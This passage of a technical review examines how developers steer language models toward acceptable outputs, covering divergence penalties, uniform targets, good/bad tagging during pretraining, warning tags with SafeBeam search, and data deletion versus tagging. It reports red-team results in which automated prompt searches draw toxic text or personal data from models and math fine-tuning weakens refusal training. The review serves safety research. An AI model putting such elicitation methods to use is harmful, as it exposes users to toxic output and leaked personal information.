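None of these models is close to the filtered distribution, p*. A model that matched p* would score 100% at pass@1 on every problem that the base model can solve at all. Even the target at β = 0.1 puts more than 99% of its probability on acceptable outputs for any problem that the base model solves at least 0.5% of the time. The trained model reached only 60.7%, so training ended long before the choice between fully acceptable distributions could matter.

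Pass@k is also an indirect measure of what the filter preserves. A model that always wrote the same correct proof for each problem would score 100% at every k with no variety. Pass@256 falls when a model stops solving some problems entirely. Suppose a base model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 46% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training changes the rates to 100% and 0%, both scores become 50%. The entropy of the lemmas, which fell from 4.14 to 2.60 under GRPO, is more direct evidence of lost variety, though it includes failed proofs as well as correct ones.

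### Rehearsing the base model's answers

Another option is to change the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary reward but replaces the usual penalty, KL(π‖π0), with one that grows when the model stops producing what the base model produced, such as KL(π0‖π). This penalty applies only to prompts that the base model already answers well, for instance those it gets right in at least six of eight attempts. On harder prompts, the model trains on the reward alone.

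Before training, an answer is sampled from the base model for each easy prompt and kept only if it is correct. The forward-KL penalty then amounts to fine-tuning on these accepted answers alongside reinforcement learning. On those prompts, the filtered distribution p* is nearly the same as the base model's distribution, because most of the base model's outputs pass the filter.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They then tested it on Bird, the benchmark that matches the training data; on Spider, a different query benchmark; and on mathematics. "Greedy" means one answer built from the most likely token at each step. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

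| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the training task, the choice of divergence made little difference to coverage, and every trained model in the table had lower coverage than the base model. Differences appeared on other tasks, such as mathematics, where the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties kept the base model's coverage and the reverse KL did worse than no penalty. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few likely outputs. The samples may also matter, since the forward KL trains the model on answers the base model wrote, while the reverse KL is computed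 on the current model's outputs.

Applying the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all prompts raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6, slightly above the base model, but the greedy score dropped to 57.4, below plain GRPO, so coverage again rose while precision fell. Training doesn't always reduce coverage, though. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics, even GRPO raised average pass@k from 65.4 to 67.7, although it lowered coverage on the two hardest benchmarks.

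### Are the base model's proportions the right target?

A developer might also want a target other than p*. The filter keeps the base model's relative probabilities, whether they reflect knowledge, as in the sentences about where people first grew potatoes, or just which phrasing happened to be common in the pretraining data. If one correct proof is 100 times as likely as another only because its phrasing was more common, there is little reason to preserve that ratio.

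Lochab and colleagues argue, mainly on grounds of robustness, for giving all correct answers the same probability. If conditions change after training and some correct answers stop working, and the developer doesn't know in advance which ones, the uniform distribution keeps the most probability on working answers in the worst case. In the five-output example, if B failed, p* would keep 56% of its probability on working answers and a model that always wrote B would keep none. A uniform distribution would keep 67% whichever output failed.

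Their second argument adds a small entropy bonus to the pass/fail reward. They state that for any sufficiently small bonus, the uniform distribution over correct answers is the unique optimum. This is strictly true only in the limit as the bonus goes to zero. With a bonus of weight τ, the optimum still gives each incorrect answer e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. This is the exponential tilt again, with a uniform distribution in place of the base model and τ in place of β.

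That comparison also shows the weakness of the uniform target, which is the filtered distribution of a base model that gives every text the same probability. If one proof can be worded in a single way and another in 99 ways, a uniform distribution over texts gives the second proof 99% of the probability. Longer texts can be worded in more ways, so rambling proofs would get much more of the probability than concise ones. A uniform distribution over methods of proof would avoid this, and Lochab and colleagues treat answers as clusters that share a reasoning strategy when they analyse the collapse. But the target would then depend on how someone distinguishes one strategy from another, a decision that isn't needed when the target uses the base model's probabilities.

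In practice their method stays far from such extremes, because it only reweights correct answers that the model has just written. It splits the reinforcement for the correct answers in a group into two parts. It divides one part equally among them, as in GRPO, and the other in inverse proportion to each answer's probability, so rarer answers gain more.

They trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives averages.

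| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | Uniform target, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | Uniform target, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Coverage rose by three to five points, and precision fell noticeably only for the smallest model. Correct answers to the same problem also contained more distinct equations, with the average score for this rising from 0.182 to 0.215. However, the main results don't include the untrained models, so they can't show whether the method recovers the coverage that GRPO loses. They also don't compare the method with a model trained towards p*. The gains show that it helps to reinforce rare correct answers, which the low-α rewards also reinforce, but they don't show that a uniform spread is a better target than the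 base model's proportions.

A developer could instead take the proportions from human answers. Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote reduces the forward KL from the distribution of human answers, just as fine-tuning on accepted samples does for p*. This would suit a developer who thinks the base model's proportions differ from those of good writers or mathematicians. The resampling loop can produce as many samples from p* as the developer has compute for, but most prompts have few human answers or none, and a single answer is almost no evidence of how often people would choose each alternative.

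## Can conditioning be built into pretraining with labelled data?

The methods so far start from a finished base model. Conditional training builds the condition into pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used this procedure:

1. Split every training document into segments: sentences for prose, lines for code.
2. Score each segment with an automatic judge.
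3. Put a "good" tag before the segment if its score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" tag otherwise.
4. Pretrain as usual on the tagged text, so that the model learns to predict the tags as well as the words.
5. To generate, start with the good tag and let the model continue.

The model still learns from the bad text, but as text that follows a bad tag. If each tag covered a whole document and the model learned perfectly, generating after the good tag would give exactly the filtered distribution, without resampling.

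### What a perfect learner would generate

Suppose each document has one tag, placed at its start. Let d(y) be the share of the training data that consists of document y, and let b(y) be 1 if the document reaches the threshold. Good tags then make up a share Z = Σ d(y) b(y) of all tags. A perfect learner reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so it follows a good tag with y with probability:

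d(y) b(y) / Z

Trained without the tags, the same learner would be a base model with π0 = d. Filtering that model's outputs at the same threshold gives π0(y) b(y) / Z, which is the same distribution. If the five outputs of the earlier example were the training documents, half of the data would carry a good tag, and 22% would be copies of B with a good tag. The model would therefore produce B after the good tag with probability 0.22/0.50 = 0.44, the same probability B has after filtering.

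The tag comes before the document but depends on all of it. To predict well after a good tag, the network has to favour openings that tend to lead to good documents, so it learns the effect of the look-ahead value without anyone estimating that value separately.

A real network only approximates this. Let π_good and π_bad be the model's distributions after each tag, and p_bad the distribution of the bad documents. The average training loss per document exceeds its minimum by:

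KL(true tag frequencies ‖ model's tag frequencies) + Z × KL(p*‖π_good) + (1 − Z) × KL(p_bad‖π_bad)

The middle term is the forward KL from the filtered distribution, so conditional training does little to remove a small remaining probability of bad outputs. The same is true of fine-tuning on accepted samples.

The judge's errors also become part of the model. If a noisy judge tags document y as good with probability s(y), the perfect learner weights y by s(y), just as resampling with an inconsistent rater does. Developers can change an output filter's threshold at any time, but to change the judge's threshold they have to relabel the data and retrain the model.

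### Tags on sentences instead of documents

Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents. A likely reason is that a document's tag gives no hint about which sentence was at fault. But segment tags change the target. Suppose the model starts every segment with a good tag. A perfect learner then writes a document whose segments all pass with probability

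d(y) / (z1 × z2 × … × zn)

where z1, …, zn are the chances, given the text so far, that each next segment passes. As with token masking, the divisor differs between documents.

In the example of the two openings, suppose "Sure" and "Well" are in separate segments from their endings. Both openings are harmless, so both get a good tag and their probabilities stay at 50:50, whereas the filter gives 75:25. If each opening were in the same segment as its ending, one tag would cover both and the result would match the filter's 75:25.

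Korbak and colleagues departed further from the filter when they generated prose. They supplied one good tag at the start and then blocked both tags, so every later sentence was untagged. The model had seen untagged sentences in training because they had left the tag off a random 1% of sentences, which were as likely to be bad as any others. A perfect learner would therefore apply the condition only to the first sentence and continue from there as the base model would. Samples of up to 128 tokens were much cleaner than the base model's, so either a clean first sentence usually leads to more clean sentences, or the network extends the tag's effect beyond its own sentence. For code, they let the model write a good tag before each new line and blocked only the bad one, which is closer to the formula.

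### Experiments on toxicity, personal information and code style

Korbak and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, at 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens each. Both numbers are tiny by current standards. There were three tasks, each with its own judge:

- **Toxicity:** the classifier Detoxify scored sentences of general text. A sentence was good if its estimated probability of being toxic was at most about 0.056%.
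- **Personal information:** a detector counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character. A single item made a sentence bad.
- **Code style:** a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python. A single violation made a line bad.

They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the scores. The table also gives average results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on each task.

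| Training | Treatment of low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Same as other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | Bad tag before the segment | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Document deleted if its average score is low | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Probability of the segment's tokens pushed down | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Segment counts less, by a factor exp(r/β) | 58.2 | 70.1 |
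| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, relative to a predicted reward | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. It had the best scores on toxicity and personal information, and only filtering beat it on code style. But the good tag doesn't guarantee a good output. The average of 0.0011 is about twice the threshold for a good sentence, 0.00056, so some samples must exceed it. A resampling loop that rejected whole outputs above that threshold would average at most 0.00056, but the experiments didn't include one.

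Reward-weighted regression did poorly, perhaps because its settings reduced the weight of undesirable text too little. Rewards for toxicity lie between −1 and 0, so with β = 1 even a certainly toxic sentence keeps 37% of its weight. For the other two tasks β was 10, which leaves nearly all weights close to 1. The toxicity model's low GLUE score may instead be due to its having a sixteenth as many updates as conditional training, since its batches were 16 times as large.

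To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, using 4,096 of GPT-3's own samples. For code, they used a version of Codex, a related model for programming. Conditional training had the best combination of low divergence and good scores on toxicity, and no other method beat it on both measures at once on the remaining tasks. However, the divergence measure penalises any method that succeeds. GPT-3 sometimes writes offensive text, which has zero probability under the filtered distribution p*, so a model that matched p* exactly would have infinite divergence from GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained without such constraints.

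Conditional training also slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage. It did worse on HumanEval, a test of writing correct programs, where filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining at pass@100. The variety of words across samples fell slightly but did not collapse. None of these measurements shows whether acceptable outputs kept their relative probabilities.

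The models remained vulnerable to hostile prompts. Another language model searched over ten rounds for prompts that would draw out bad text, and all the models' scores were still getting worse at the end. The most effective prompt against the ordinary toxicity model led to an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. For personal information, the conditional model did far better on average, but the worst prompt found for it, a list of email addresses, drew out more than the worst one found for the ordinary model.

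In these tests, the good tag came before the hostile opening. In the training data, a good tag never precedes a sentence that scores as bad, so a good tag followed by an insult has a probability of zero or close to it. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing by zero or nearly zero, so the model's behaviour depends on how the network generalizes. A filter that scores only the reply avoids this problem because it conditions on the reply being acceptable, whatever the prompt.

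### A warning tag inside the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used a single tag to warn of potentially unsafe content and inserted it only into unsafe texts, at random places amounting to 5% of each text's length.

A model that learned this data perfectly would give the tag a high probability wherever the text so far suggests that the whole text is unsafe, so the tag's probability estimates one minus the look-ahead value. Their search procedure, SafeBeam, uses this probability during generation. It extends several candidate texts in parallel. At each step, it discards the half with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest. It can therefore abandon an opening like "Well" before generating the bad ending. However, it doesn't sample from p*, because it looks for the most likely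 text and discards half of the candidates even when all are harmless.

Maini and colleagues combined the tags with other changes to the pretraining data. After pretraining, they trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which brought the success rate of harmful requests close to zero in every model. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which weakened the effect of this training, and measured the success rate again.

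| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| + unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| + example refusals | 25.1% |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% |
| + warning tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The last row adds both the tags and the search, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. Before the tags were added, the changes to the data left the average score on nine standard benchmarks at about 43%.

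The labels were noisy. One model tested as a judge rated an article about robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for danger, citing self-harm and radiation, and another found illegal activity in Christmas worksheets for kindergarten. The researchers chose better judges, but used the higher of two judges' scores to miss as little as possible, which produces more false alarms. A false alarm does less damage with tags than with deletion, because the model being trained still learns what the text contains.

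### Does it matter when tagging starts?

A developer could pretrain normally and introduce the tags later. Korbak and colleagues tested this by taking ordinary models after 50% or 90% of the training tokens and using each of the five methods for the rest. Conditional training from the start was better than any of these runs on all three tasks. For personal information, its score was 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 after fine-tuning on the last 1.66 billion tokens and 0.0023 after fine-tuning on the last 330 million. (The paper gives the last amount as 3.3 billion in one place, which would be the entire budget.)

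The comparison favours early tagging in two ways. A model tagged from the start trains on far more scored text, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the amount of feedback. Adding new tags to a trained model also made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, a large part of the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues left out fine-tuning with a KL penalty because they could not get competitive results from it, so the experiments don't show how conditional training compares with the usual method at its best.

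Maini and colleagues found a larger gap after the mathematics fine-tuning. About 8% of harmful requests succeeded against the model pretrained with tags, compared with about 30% against a model with standard pretraining that was first trained on the tags during instruction tuning. The first model had apparently also trained on the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons, so the drop from 20.0% to 8.4% in the table is probably a better estimate of what the tags and SafeBeam contributed.

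The best time to introduce labelled data can depend on how the model is sampled. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, using the same tags and rewritten data. They introduced the tags and rewritten data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then. With SafeBeam, the models were generally safest when the tags were there from the start. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tags, starting after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models.

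This fits how SafeBeam works, since it relies on the tag's probability, which becomes more accurate with more training on tagged text. Sam and colleagues suggest this explanation, and found that safe and harmful texts were easiest to distinguish using the network's internal activations when tagging started earliest. However, SafeBeam better resisted attack strings optimized for each model when tagging started after 20% or 60% of training than when it started earliest. The models with an earlier start also saw more of the special data, so timing and quantity varied together. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because more of this data didn't consistently make the models safer.

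### Tagging bad text or deleting it

A perfect learner trained only on the documents that pass would also produce d(y) b(y) / Z. Deleting the documents that fail and tagging documents therefore have the same target distribution, and any difference between their results comes from limited data and imperfect learning.

Deleting documents leaves less text to learn from. Korbak and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed, so their filtered models went through the remaining documents several times. On personal information and code style, these models ended up further from the large reference model than any of the others did. The GLUE results are weaker evidence, because on toxicity the filtered model trails the conditional one by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

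A model that has never seen bad text may also handle it badly when a user supplies some. In the table from Maini and colleagues, training on only the safest text raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, the base model trained on safe text alone was the least safe of their four. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of toxic text in the training data of one-billion-parameter models. More toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also made the model represent toxicity more distinctly internally. Methods that suppress toxicity during generation, such as shifting the network's activations, then removed it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

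However, the effect of removing data depends on what is removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing a subject, such as medicine, from the training data. Models trained this way could still recognize the missing subject. Deleting whole documents made it harder to train them to refuse questions about it, but deleting individual tokens made it easier. The paper's explanation is that a model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This doesn't help with toxicity, since toxic text mostly consists of familiar words in unfamiliar combinations. It also makes it hard for developers to control several removed subjects separately, because all of them are equally unfamiliar to the model.

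Keeping bad text without tags can make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More documents about misaligned AI led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while more documents about aligned AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that toxic data can help, because their base model also got worse, and the benefit appeared only once another method suppressed the toxicity. Similarly, a tag marking text as bad helps only if the system then avoids generating the text that follows it.

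### Tags for source and quality

A tag can make outputs less toxic without referring to toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with each one's web address placed before its text. Prompting these models with the address of the English Wikipedia made their samples significantly less toxic, measured with the same classifier and sampling settings that Korbak and colleagues used. The same prefix also reduced the toxicity of a model trained without addresses, but by less.

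This conditions on a different event. A perfect learner would produce encyclopedia articles in their usual proportions and drop harmless recipes and love stories, which p* would keep. The low toxicity is a by-product of what Wikipedia contains.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) condition on document quality in *Introspective X Training*. A judge model rated documents for features such as expertise and accuracy, and each rated document got one of five labels, from low to high. Labelling only some of the mathematics and code data raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7 for a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. They also continued training a partly trained model on labelled text. It did better than ordinary training when a label preceded the test question, and about as well when there was no label. The Bayesian account predicts this, since a perfect learner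 that gets no label draws from the unconditioned data.

Cui and colleagues continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. Compared with ordinary training, adding labels raised the model's HumanEval score by 10.3 points but lowered its score on another programming test by 4.7 points. The labels were based on a general standard of good writing. The researchers found a similar loss when they used short written critiques as labels, which they attribute to that standard's poor fit to code.
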